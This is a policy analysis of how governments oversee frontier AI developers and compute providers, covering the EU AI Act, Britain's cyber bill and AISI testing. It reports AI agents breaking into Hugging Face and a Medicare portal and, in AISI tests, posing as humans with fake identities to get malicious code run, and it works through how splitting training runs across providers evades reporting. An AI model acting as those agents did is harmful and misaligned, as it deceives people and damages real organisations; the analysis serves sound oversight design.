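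The Commission can demand documents from the developer and, if these don't settle its questions, evaluate the model. To do so, it can appoint independent experts and require access to the model, including its source code. It can also make the developer restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. A developer that refuses access or breaks its duties risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $100 billion of turnover, the maximum fine would be $3 billion, six times the most it could pay in periodic penalties under DORA.

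These powers are strong, but only over those who want European customers. A developer that trains a model in Johor and sells it only in Asia has no duties under the Act. The same is true of a developer that uses its model only internally and outside Europe, even though an unreleased model could be stolen or escape its developer's control.

The Act does not supervise companies that only rent out chips. They have no duty to report a customer's training run, check who the customer is or confirm the developer's figures. In the Johor example, the developer might tell the Commission that it used 2 × 10^25 FLOP when the true figure was 10^26. The Singapore company's bills would probably reveal the difference, but the Commission could only ask the company to share them voluntarily.

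The EU could narrow this gap by letting developers sell a large model in Europe only if their compute provider had kept records of the training and would confirm them. The Singapore company would still have no duty to the EU, but it would lose customers if it refused. Under a purely voluntary arrangement, disclosure might drive customers away. The rule would affect even a small AI cloud with no European sales, but it would not cover models that developers never meant to sell in Europe.

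### The AI clause in Britain's cyber security bill

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its government has instead added an AI clause to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the 2018 security rules for essential services such as energy, water and health. Twelve regulators apply those rules, according to the government's *Summary of the Bill*. The bill would also let the regulators designate critical suppliers to the services they regulate and impose security duties on those suppliers.

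The government introduced the bill in November 2025, 11 months before the clause appeared, and the Commons completed its stages on 16 June 2026 (UK Parliament, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2025). In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Several members of the House of Lords then proposed amendments to give statutory powers to the AI Security Institute, which tests models with developers' agreement. Mondaq attributes three of these amendments to Lord Tarassenko, and a list published by UK Parliament includes one from Lord Clement-Jones that refers to inspection and enforcement powers for the institute.

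The government was less definite at first. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, warned that Britain depended on technology developed abroad and promised to legislate "wherever necessary", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, replied that his announcement contained no new regulatory power. She also feared that only the victims of incidents, such as hospitals, might have to report them, and not AI companies.

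The government put forward its own amendment on 19 October. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment is meant to help the government understand how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Ministers would settle further details in secondary legislation after consulting industry.

Critics disagree about how far the clause goes. In the UnHerd opinion article *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) argues that the clause would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and make them test their own models. Companies that refused could face sanctions. On her reading, the developer of a model used by a British energy company or data centre could count as a critical supplier, even if the model was free to download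 and the company had built its own system on it.

Miller, the head of technology at an AI security company, writes in *Cyber security* that the clause is too weak. He says it lets the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. A company would not have to report a near miss, such as an agent that tried to steal passwords and failed. According to Miller, an MP pressed the minister to name an incident that the clause would cover, and the minister said he might need to answer her by letter.

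Both writers are arguing for a position, and Miller's company has an interest in the monitoring he recommends. The words he quotes and the purpose Telecompaper reports suggest that the power mainly concerns incidents. If so, Smith may be right about how much officials could do once an agent had attacked someone, but officials would have no general right to examine a model beforehand. Secondary legislation could widen or narrow the power, and the minister's answer suggests the government had not fully worked out how to use it.

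Even on Smith's broad reading, British officials could not enter a developer's office in San Francisco without American consent. But they could demand documents, act against the developer's British business, or put pressure on the British companies that use its models.

The bill covers some compute providers directly. According to Westminster Brief, the government told the Lords in July that data centres above the bill's size thresholds would become essential services. The 2018 rules already apply to large cloud companies that serve British customers, including those with headquarters abroad. But the duties under both are meant to prevent hacking, power cuts and other disruption. A provider could meet them all while renting out 100,000 chips for a training run that no government knew about.

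Telecompaper also reports that the British government wants to restrict international information sharing to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States). Malaysia and Singapore are not among them. If the restriction covered information about a provider in Johor, British officials might be unable to share it with the two governments best placed to act.

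According to Miller, the Lords added the AI clause and MPs have since debated it. The bill had not become law by 1 December 2026, when ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* called it "upcoming". After a cyber attack on Britain's benefits department in late November, the government still planned to pass the bill. The prime minister said AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack, and IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) reports that the investigation was still under way.

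### Would companies withhold their products?

The main objection to using market access is that companies may decide the market isn't worth the trouble of complying. Smith points out that Britain has no general-purpose AI developer and depends on American and Chinese models. Its companies need the newest ones to defend themselves as well as to do business. In October, for example, someone used OpenAI's tools to discover a weakness in PHP, a programming language behind a large share of the world's websites. If British companies got such tools months late, attackers elsewhere could use them first.

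She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which compared releases of AI models in Britain and the EU with those in the United States. Companies delayed or withheld 7% of releases in Britain and 11% in the EU.

Some companies have delayed or withheld products in the EU. Google launched its chatbot Bard there several months later than in Britain and America, after Ireland's privacy regulator raised concerns. In 2025 Meta did not license its Llama 4 models to people and companies based in the EU, although it allowed Europeans to use products others built with them.

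The percentages are smaller than the objection might suggest. In the EU, 89% of releases arrived without a delay, and the other 11% came late or never came. An AI law can't explain Britain's 7%, because Britain had none. Privacy law, competition law, a shortage of chips or a company's own marketing plans could all hold up a release. If Britain is a fair comparison, the EU's additional rules account for about four late or missing releases in every hundred. This estimate is rough, because the EU differs from Britain in more than its AI law.

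A count of releases may also understate the harm, because a minor update counts as much as the most capable model of the year. The count covers a period before the Commission could fine developers under the AI Act, and companies might react more strongly now that it can.

Companies that leave a market often come back. In March 2023 Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there, leaving Italians without it for about four weeks. OpenAI restored the service after giving users more information and more control over their data. The regulator had no obvious way to get those changes by asking.

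A regulator may also want a delay. Narayan told developers not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks. If a developer holds back a dangerous model until it has improved the safeguards, the delay is counted as a harm, even though the public may be safer. Stuart Harvey, who runs a data company, told ITPro that developers were unlikely to be transparent voluntarily and that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating there.

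The objection applies less to the largest cloud companies than to developers. A developer can leave a country out of a launch by changing a setting, and add it later. A cloud company that withdrew from European finance would abandon long-term contracts and data centres it had already built, and lose its customers to rivals.

A regulator's leverage also depends on the size of its market. The EU's economy is about five times as large as Britain's, so Britain has less room to impose expensive conditions alone. Britain could reduce the cost to developers by asking for documents and tests they already prepare for the European Commission. A much smaller country could make the same request, but a developer that found even this too much trouble could leave the country out of its next launch and lose few sales.

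## What have foreign AI developers shown governments that cannot compel them?

No British law requires AI developers to let officials test their models, but the largest American developers have let the AI Security Institute (AISI) test many of theirs, often before release. In September 2026 the US government asked two of those developers to hold back their newest models. The European Commission had less success with one of the same companies. The Australian public did not learn that an AI agent had broken into a government website until about three months after it happened.

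### Why a model is easier to share than compute records

No government without legal leverage appears to have obtained regular access to a foreign compute provider's records of training runs. The closest current evidence on voluntary cooperation comes from government access to foreign developers' models, which also involves valuable secrets and companies whose offices the government cannot enter. Some companies, such as Google, both develop models and rent out chips.

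A developer, however, has less to lose than a compute provider. When a developer lets officials test a model, it reveals information about its own product, can end the access at any time, and gets expert testing in return. A compute provider that opens its records reveals its customers' business. Some developers also already use outside testers. Google DeepMind (2025), for example, lists private organisations such as Apollo Research among the testers of its models, including Gemini 3. In the earlier inequality, the benefit of cooperating (B) is therefore larger for the developer and the loss from disclosing (D) is smaller.

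Officials can also see for themselves how a model handles a task, although they have to trust the developer to release the same version. They would have to take much more on trust when relying on a provider's usage records.

But testing reveals little about how many chips trained the model, where they were or who owned them. It also can't start until there is a model to test, and much of the training may be over by then. No developer appears to have said that it shows AISI its compute records.

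### What AISI has tested

Developers agreed to submit new models for testing at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, the month the British government set up AISI. Six months later, MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee were concerned by suggestions that some developers had not given the institute access before release. The committee's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence* called on the next government to name any developer that had refused and report its reasons.

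Access seems to have improved after that. In a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2025), the AI minister said AISI had tested more than 30 models, some before release and some after. In August 2026 he said Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from major Western companies, according to International Business Times UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. His claim leaves out Chinese developers, though anyone can download and test many of their models after release.

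Outsiders cannot check the minister's claim, because the government does not publish a list of the models AISI has seen. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI the same early access to their models as Google DeepMind had given to Gemini 3. Narayan (2026) replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that the government does not give "a running commentary" on testing. This secrecy may make companies more willing to take part, but it also protects any that refuse.

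### What the tests found

AISI employs roughly 100 people from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), they have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have tested, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. They share the results with the developers, who "try to fix it, report something back to us," said Davies, a computer scientist at the institute.

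The clearest published sign of progress is that universal jailbreaks, which are general methods of getting round a model's safety rules, take longer to find. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that AISI's testers needed minutes to find one in an earlier generation of models and several hours in a later one, roughly 40 times as long. They could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested.

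The figure does not show how much of the improvement was due to AISI. Developers also strengthen safeguards to satisfy customers and avoid scandals. The department that announced the result was also responsible for AISI. Still, Davies's account and the company's willingness to keep sending models suggest that developers find the tests useful.

AISI has also observed dangerous behaviour in models that the public could not use. In August 2026 it disclosed that agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, had taken actions nobody asked for during its cyber security tests. The agents ran on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. One created fake online identities and posed as a human while seeking approval to run malicious code on a live website, The Indian Express reported.

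Narayan said that the actions had failed and that AISI had quickly stopped them. British officials could not have studied those versions of the models without the developers' permission. The episode also gives developers a reason to be careful about who gets access, since AISI acknowledged that some agents had directed "sustained, potentially harmful activity" at real people and organisations.

### What officials and companies told MPs

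AISI can tell a developer about a fault but cannot make the developer fix it. ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* reports that in September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, warned that British regulators had no power to test AI systems before release or to block any that posed unacceptable risks.

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee took up the problem the following month and invited OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta to a hearing on 13 October. The committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) lists proposed questions, including whether companies should decide for themselves if their models need independent safety testing.

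AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told the hearing that the institute does not certify, approve or reject models, Infobae reported. He acknowledged that it could not stop a company from publishing a model, even if AISI considered the model dangerous. Cat Little, the most senior official in the Cabinet Office, which is now responsible for AISI, confirmed that the whole regime was voluntary for now.

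The four companies disagreed about whether that should change. Liam Booth-Smith of Anthropic said the rules should be mandatory. Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI said some elements should be, starting with incident reporting, and that relying on voluntary commitments was not a good long-term plan. Neither Owen Larter of Google DeepMind nor Rob Sherman of Meta endorsed a new law. When asked directly whether he supported a mandatory framework, Larter said his company's priority was to work on standards. Sherman welcomed Britain's existing sector regulators.

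OpenAI and Anthropic might have had commercial reasons for their position, since a law would also bind less careful competitors. Supporting a law in general terms also commits a company to little until Parliament writes the details. But both had taken part in voluntary testing, so their view that it is not enough deserves some weight.

According to TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*, Booth-Smith also promised that Anthropic would withdraw a model if AISI or the intelligence agencies warned about it and the evidence of danger was convincing. Duff Gordon said that OpenAI would investigate such a warning immediately and could halt the model's training or deployment if it controlled the model. OpenAI does not always control a model that another company provides to customers, and when it doesn't, the company running the model on its own machines might have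 to switch it off.

These promises leave the developer to judge whether the evidence is good enough. Duff Gordon cited OpenAI's decision to scrap the release of GPT-6.1 Astra as proof that the company takes safety seriously, according to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*. That decision presumably cost OpenAI money, but the company acted on its own findings. A better test would be a case where AISI considered a model dangerous and the developer disagreed.

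### The committee's recommendations

In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praised AISI's work but found that voluntary cooperation could not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when officials and companies disagree about safety. They listed ten gaps in Britain's safeguards, including the lack of statutory powers for model access.

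A House of Commons select committee called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a regulator separate from AISI. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the regulator would be able to require independent checks of developers' safety claims, pause high-risk training, prohibit deployment and suspend services. Keeping it separate might help AISI's scientists stay on good terms with developers, although companies would probably be more guarded if they expected the scientists to pass everything on to the regulator.

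The MPs acknowledged that companies based in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. The committee therefore also wants an international convention on AI safety, which it hopes Britain will pursue during its G20 presidency in 2027.

### Did the United States block foreign testers?

In October 2026 Infosecurity Magazine reported that the Trump administration had blocked all testing bodies outside the United States from accessing frontier models. LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences 'likely, if not inevitable', minister warns* also referred to a White House "ban". Reports based on officials and letters describe something narrower, which came a few months after an actual ban on foreign access.

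According to the *Open Letter Opposing the Suspension of Australian and US Allies Access* (2026), on 12 June the US government issued an export control directive that suspended every foreign national's access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic complied by disabling both for all customers worldwide. The letter's signatories were campaigning against the directive, but a Bloomberg report carried by Business Standard, *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, also describes a US block on releasing Anthropic's latest models to foreign nationals.

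A minister told the House of Lords that AISI had tested both models before release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Ticong notes in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that AISI could test Mythos 5 even though access was otherwise restricted to selected American organisations after a US government review.

On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI access. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time Anthropic had excluded the institute from its pre-release testing. De Zoete wrote to Liam Byrne, the business committee's chair, that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. At about the same time, AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

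On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American officials had reviewed them. Politico's sources were a senior US official and a person familiar with the matter, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. A British official then confirmed the story to Bloomberg.

The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes the senior US official as saying this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". He explained that the government wanted to secure American systems before the companies shared the models with partners abroad. If the policy applied to every model, American officials must have either finished reviewing GPT-6 Astra before AISI received it or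 made an exception.

It is less clear how many models AISI did not receive. Two days before Politico's story, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reported that the request covered these models too, but neither company had confirmed it. Mythos 5.1 is the only model that AISI has publicly said it did not receive.

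Narayan announced on 12 October that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, but named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so testing a Google model does not prove that the other two had resumed sharing. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access. ITPro reported that AISI had again obtained major American models before release.

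The evidence suggests that a US request delayed British testing, probably for several weeks. It does not establish that all foreign testers were legally banned until October. The official's description of the policy could apply to testers in any country, but the reported request named only AISI.

### How a home state can overrule a company's goodwill

Anthropic appears to have followed the request, although it declined to comment on Politico's report. Enikos' *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν* reports that when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, it said it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more domestic and international partners. The same article describes the companies as having to choose between withholding models from AISI and angering the White House.

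The White House had strong leverage because the US government had used export controls three months earlier to cut off two of Anthropic's models, so the companies knew that a request could become an order. AISI could offer useful tests and a good working relationship, but it could not impose a comparable loss. In the earlier inequality, the home state had increased the disadvantages of cooperating with a foreign government.

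Britain responded by negotiating with Washington and the companies. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes Narayan saying the government had worked with both for several weeks "to retain access", including at the United Nations in New York. Asked how long the result would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". In July, after the first American restrictions, the chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Government must set out strategy to achieve sovereign AI capabilities* inquiry had warned that partners could cut Britain off on a whim.

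The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* suggested, more reassuringly, that withholding one model might be an isolated decision, since AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra only days before and an earlier version of Mythos in April. The White House also asked for a delay, not a permanent refusal. A few weeks might hardly matter for research on long-term trends, but if a developer releases the model during those weeks, AISI loses its chance to find faults before the public can use it.

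Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute dependent on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make testing mandatory. A British law might have helped in September, because the companies could have told the White House that they had to submit their models to sell them in Britain. It would have helped less against a binding American order like the one in June, because an American company would probably give up British sales rather than defy the government with jurisdiction over its headquarters.

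A compute provider's home state could interfere in the same way, so the sixth government in the Johor example might have to persuade Singapore as well as the company.

### OpenAI's offer to the European Commission

In May 2026, before the American restrictions, Britain had better access to Anthropic's Mythos than the European Commission did. The model had alarmed governments because it could find weaknesses in software. Anthropic had limited it to selected technology and security companies, and Britain's AISI was the only European authority that had tested it directly, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

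The Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos without obtaining access. OpenAI, meanwhile, approached the Commission and offered access to its cyber security model, GPT-5.5 Cyber. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said a similar result would be "an ideal outcome" for the talks with Anthropic.

Regnier would not say whether the Commission had asked Anthropic for access, so the lack of a deal doesn't prove that Anthropic refused. The Commission also had not decided who would use OpenAI's model. The candidates included its AI Office, its technology department and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Regnier promised security precautions but gave no details. A developer might reasonably hesitate to share a model that could help hackers without knowing who would receive it and how they would protect it.

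Legal power cannot explain the difference between Britain and the EU in May, because Britain had no AI law and the Commission could not enforce the EU's until August. The most likely explanation is that AISI had already tested Anthropic's models and had staff ready to do the work. OpenAI's offer shows that a company may also volunteer access without such a history. OpenAI may have hoped to look more helpful than its competitor.

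### What Australia learned about an intrusion

Australia needed information about a past breach. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a government portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and gained access to files. Australian officials disclosed the breach on 23 September. Narayan told reporters in October that the government knew of no access to personal medical records and had found no evidence of a wider compromise.

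Slow reporting accounts for only part of the three months, because someone first had to notice what the agent had done. A law requiring a report within a day of discovery would not help if discovery took two months. Neal Swaelens, who runs Manifold Security, told Infosecurity Magazine that the incident had taken months to detect and disclose. He argued that a reporting duty would achieve little unless companies also monitored their agents as the agents worked.

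Incident reports are more like compute records than model tests are. A government may not know that an incident has happened, just as it may not know about a secret training run, so it depends on the company to search its own logs and report what it finds. Companies sometimes do this thoroughly. Anthropic, for example, reviewed more than 141,000 cyber security test runs and disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three real organisations. Outsiders who have not seen the logs cannot tell whether there were others.

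### Speed, completeness and who decided

| Case | Speed | Completeness | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's usual testing | Often before release | Almost every major Western model, according to the minister, but no public list | The developers |
| AISI and Mythos 5.1 | No access before release | None at launch | Anthropic, apparently at the White House's request |
| The Commission and Mythos, May 2026 | No access after four or five meetings | None | Anthropic, if the Commission had asked |
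| The Commission and GPT-5.5 Cyber, May 2026 | OpenAI offered before any public request | Users and terms still undecided | OpenAI |
| The Medicare intrusion | Public after about three months | No evidence of wider compromise, according to the government | Australian officials made the announcement |

AISI got the earliest and broadest access, and it had the most to offer in return. Few governments could copy it, because they would need dozens of specialists whom developers trusted with unreleased models. In May, even the Commission had not decided which of its staff would do the testing. A smaller government could ask AISI to share its findings, but AISI would have to consider whether developers would still send it their models if it did.

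## Could voluntary arrangements replace formal powers over frontier compute?

Voluntary arrangements could probably handle some oversight of frontier compute, such as identifying the customers behind very large orders. They are unlikely to expose a provider that lies or to stop a training run that its developer wants to finish. Nobody appears to have tried a full voluntary arrangement for compute, but most of its parts could come from the agreements on Swift and published proposals for customer checks.

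### A memorandum between regulators and providers

Suppose regulators from a dozen countries sign a memorandum of understanding with the largest compute providers, including Amazon, Microsoft, Google and some of the bigger neoclouds. It is not legally binding, and a provider may leave at any time. It has five main terms:

1. An authority in each provider's home state acts as lead overseer and deals with the provider on behalf of the others.
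2. The provider finds out who owns and controls any customer that wants enough chips for a very large training run.
3. The provider tells the lead overseer when a customer's computing approaches 10^26 FLOP, and again when it passes that threshold.
4. The provider keeps its billing and ownership records for several years, and preserves more detailed data if the lead overseer asks.
5. The other authorities receive the size and dates of each run and the customer's country, but learn the customer's name only if the run passes the threshold. They keep all of this confidential.

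Egan and Heim detailed the customer checks, although they proposed them as a duty under US law. A customer would supply proof of incorporation, the names of its directors and board members, and details of anyone who controlled the company or owned at least 25% of it. The provider would check these against official registers, ask what the compute was for and investigate any plan to sublet it. Companies already have most of this information because their banks require it.

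A customer could seldom reach the threshold without warning, because an order that large costs tens of millions of dollars and the customer usually has to negotiate it with sales staff and reserve the chips in advance. For customers who buy compute gradually, Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold. They expect few customers to be near the threshold, because most use either far less compute or far more.

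The lead overseer for the three largest cloud companies would be American, which might worry their foreign customers. Heim and colleagues suggest that American providers could report a customer in an allied country to that country's government, which would then share some information with the US government. The French government, for example, would learn about French developers' training runs on American companies' chips, but would learn about other developers' runs only if another government told it.

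*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) notes the objection that customer checks by cloud companies are incompatible with privacy rules. The objection is weaker against a scheme limited to companies that rent thousands of chips, because the provider would need personal details of only a few directors and owners. Sending even those details abroad could be difficult, though, as Heim and colleagues point out that the European Court of Justice has overturned two successive frameworks for transferring personal data from the EU to the United States.

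### A Financial Action Task Force for compute

A dozen regulators could not cover every country a customer might move to. Egan and Heim therefore propose an intergovernmental body for compute controls, modelled on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989 to fight money laundering. The FATF publishes 40 recommendations, including customer checks, and its members write them into their own laws. It also lists countries with weak safeguards and calls on members to take extra care with customers from those countries. A compute body could agree on a format for reports and name the countries whose providers don't check their customers.

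The FATF works through national laws, so it is a better model for governments willing to legislate than for those that hope to avoid legislation. Heim and colleagues also expect less agreement on compute than on money laundering. Most governments want to stop money reaching terrorists, but some might use weak AI rules to attract data centres, much as Ireland used low taxes to attract multinational companies.

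US bank reporting is a discouraging precedent for relying on voluntary cooperation. Egan and Heim recount that regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting duties from 1972 to 1985, and that compliance was low. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, though some customers responded by trying harder to avoid detection. Compute providers might comply more readily than banks, because they would have only a few customers to report, while banks had to monitor huge numbers of payments. But a memorandum would not even create a legal duty like the one the banks neglected.

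### Which tasks could rely on consent?

| Task | Is consent enough? | A past case that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying large customers | Usually, at large providers | Cloud companies disclosed data in about 60% of direct police requests in 2014 |
| Reporting training runs | Only if customers have agreed to disclosure | Two of 16 AI companies showed that they had shared non-public information with the US government |
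| Checking reports | Not if the provider has something to hide | BCCI gave false accounts to its regulators |
| Preserving records after an incident | Probably, for a while | Providers could delete data while police waited months for a treaty request |
| Stopping a run | Rarely | Swift disconnected Iranian banks after the EU passed binding rules |

Large providers can identify ordinary customers cheaply, and they want to know who will pay the bill. It is harder to find out who is behind a customer that acts as a front. In the Megaspeed affair, a check on Speedmatrix's registration would have led to its parent in Singapore, not to Alibaba, which allegedly used the chips. Banks sometimes commission intelligence reports on the owners of risky customers, and Heim and colleagues think similar checks may be necessary for compute. But a provider has little commercial reason to pay for an investigation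 that might lose it a customer.

Reporting a run breaches a customer's confidentiality unless the customer has agreed to it in advance. The signatories could solve this for new customers by adding a disclosure clause to their standard contracts. The problem would last longer for existing contracts, since some Chinese customers in Southeast Asia have reserved chips for five to seven years.

The figures in a report would also be rough. Heim and colleagues suggest using readings from the chips or from power meters to refine estimates based on billed chip-hours. Either way, the provider measures all the compute the customer used, and Egan and Heim note that development can take two to four times as much compute as the final training run. A customer that used 10^26 FLOP might therefore have used only 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP for the final training run.

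Providers could separate training from other work with software that recognises patterns in chip activity and network traffic. Researchers have reached 95% accuracy in distinguishing AI workloads with ten different model designs. Heim and colleagues warn that the test conditions were more controlled than those in a real data centre, and that a 5% error rate might still be too high if each mistake meant reporting an innocent customer.

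Deliberate omissions from declarations of compute use matter more than honest mistakes. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates checking declared uses of compute from finding undeclared ones. An inspector can check a declared run by repeating a small part of the computation and comparing the results. To find undeclared runs, the inspector has to account for all the work done in known data centres and then look for hidden data centres.

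In a 2025 working paper that had not yet been formally peer reviewed, Baker and colleagues describe six ways to do this. Three use technology: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The others rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies. They judge that a determined state could probably get round the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start sooner, although nobody knows how well they would work.

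Providers could volunteer to test the technical methods, and Baker and colleagues list voluntary commitments by companies as one way to run pilots. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes wider benefits from an internationally accepted way to verify developers' claims, including their training compute, without exposing secrets. But a provider that is hiding a run can decline the devices or leave the memorandum. Whistleblowing also depends on law, because an engineer who reports an employer to a foreign regulator could be sued for breach of confidence.

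Voluntary cooperation looks most promising for preserving records. Suppose an AI agent attacks a hospital and investigators want to know where someone trained the underlying model. The lead overseer could phone the provider the same day and ask it not to delete anything. Agreeing would take the provider little effort and would not yet reveal anything. The provider might be less willing if the records could expose it to liability for the damage, and privacy law might limit how long it could keep personal data without a formal order. Investigators would still need permission or a legal power to read the saved records.

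A provider can cut off a customer's access to chips within minutes, but doing so at a regulator's request could be very expensive. At an assumed price of $2 an hour for each chip, a 90-day run on 32,500 chips brings in about $140 million. A provider that stopped it halfway would lose about $70 million and might owe the customer damages. The customer could also resume the run with another provider, because developers regularly save their progress. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that governments or an international body require all large providers to refuse unverified customers above set limits. Under a voluntary memorandum, each provider would have to judge the danger for itself, probably on the word of an official who could not share all the evidence.

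### One training run on five companies' chips

A developer could also divide a run so that no provider had anything to report. Take a run of 10^26 FLOP that lasts 90 days. An H100 working at 40% of its peak speed performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, or 3.1 × 10^21 over the 90 days, so the run needs about 32,500 of them. (Heim and colleagues estimate about 60,000 at 34% of peak speed, and the lower rate of use explains only part of the difference.)

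If the developer rents 6,500 chips from each of five providers, each provider sees 2 × 10^25 FLOP. That is a fifth of the reporting threshold and well below the first warning at 50%, so all five could fully comply with the memorandum without reporting anything.

Bankers call this "structuring", after customers who divided large cash payments to stay below the $10,000 at which banks had to report them. To detect it in compute, someone has to add up the five shares, so each provider must also report smaller customers. A reporting floor of 10^25 FLOP would reveal an equal split of this run among as many as ten providers. A lower floor would catch finer splits but would also cover many more companies that aren't evading reporting.

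Each report would need to contain:

- the customer's ultimate owner, since the developer might use five subsidiaries with different names
- the number and type of chips, and the dates of the rental
- the estimated FLOP, including compute the customer had booked but not yet used
- how much data the chips exchanged with other data centres

If providers reported bookings, the lead overseer could see the whole 10^26 FLOP before training began. With only monthly reports of past use, the pooled total would reach 33% of the threshold on day 30 and 67% on day 60, leaving a month to investigate. GovAI's *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service* proposed that the US government collect totals for each region twice a year to spot structuring. Those totals could show a trend, but this run could start and finish between two collections.

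Providers that sent each other such details might break competition law. Egan and Heim are fairly optimistic about this, because US authorities have said a well-designed scheme for sharing information about cyber threats would be unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They also suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic technique that would let two providers find the customers they share without revealing the rest of their lists. The technique would not match two shell companies with the same hidden owner, so the providers would have to check ownership first. Sending all reports to the lead overseers would be simpler, provided the overseers combined their figures.

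Pooling works only if at least four of the five providers take part. Four reports total 8 × 10^25 FLOP, just enough to trigger the 80% warning, but two total only 4 × 10^25, so nobody receives a warning. A developer that knew which providers had signed could use the others.

Even if the five shares had the same owner, that would not prove they belonged to one run, because a large company might be training five separate models. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) suggests that providers might detect a divided run from the volume of data moving between groups of chips and the internet addresses they contact. But newer training methods can reduce how often distant chips need to exchange results, often by a factor of up to 500. The chips used to train the model INTELLECT-1 were connected over the internet and synchronised only once every 38 minutes. A developer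 could lengthen the interval to disguise the pattern.

The models that start-ups had trained across continents by mid-2025 had about 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and performed worse than others of similar size. Kryś and colleagues could not say whether the methods would keep up with the frontier. Large developers, however, have trained frontier models across several of their own data centres, so distance is no longer a complete barrier. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if distributed training continues to scale, regulators could within a decade lose the ability to physically detect frontier runs.

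Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible*, are more hopeful that divided runs can be caught using what cloud companies can realistically observe. Heim and colleagues add that larger runs are harder to hide by splitting. If a developer divided a run of 10^27 FLOP among the same five companies, each would see 2 × 10^26, twice the threshold. To hide the run, the developer would need more than ten providers with thousands of chips to spare. Splitting is therefore most useful for runs that only just exceed the threshold, so regulators could discourage it by setting the threshold well below the compute used to train the models that worry them.

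### Four refusals

The small AI cloud company in the earlier inequality had no sales in the regulator's country and would refuse to cooperate even if a sanction were certain. Twelve regulators acting together would have more influence, because the company might have customers in one of the other 11 countries. If it didn't, they would have to rely on its home state, its host state or its chip supplier. The EU could also reach it through any of its customers that sell models in Europe. None of these methods requires the company to agree that oversight is a good idea.

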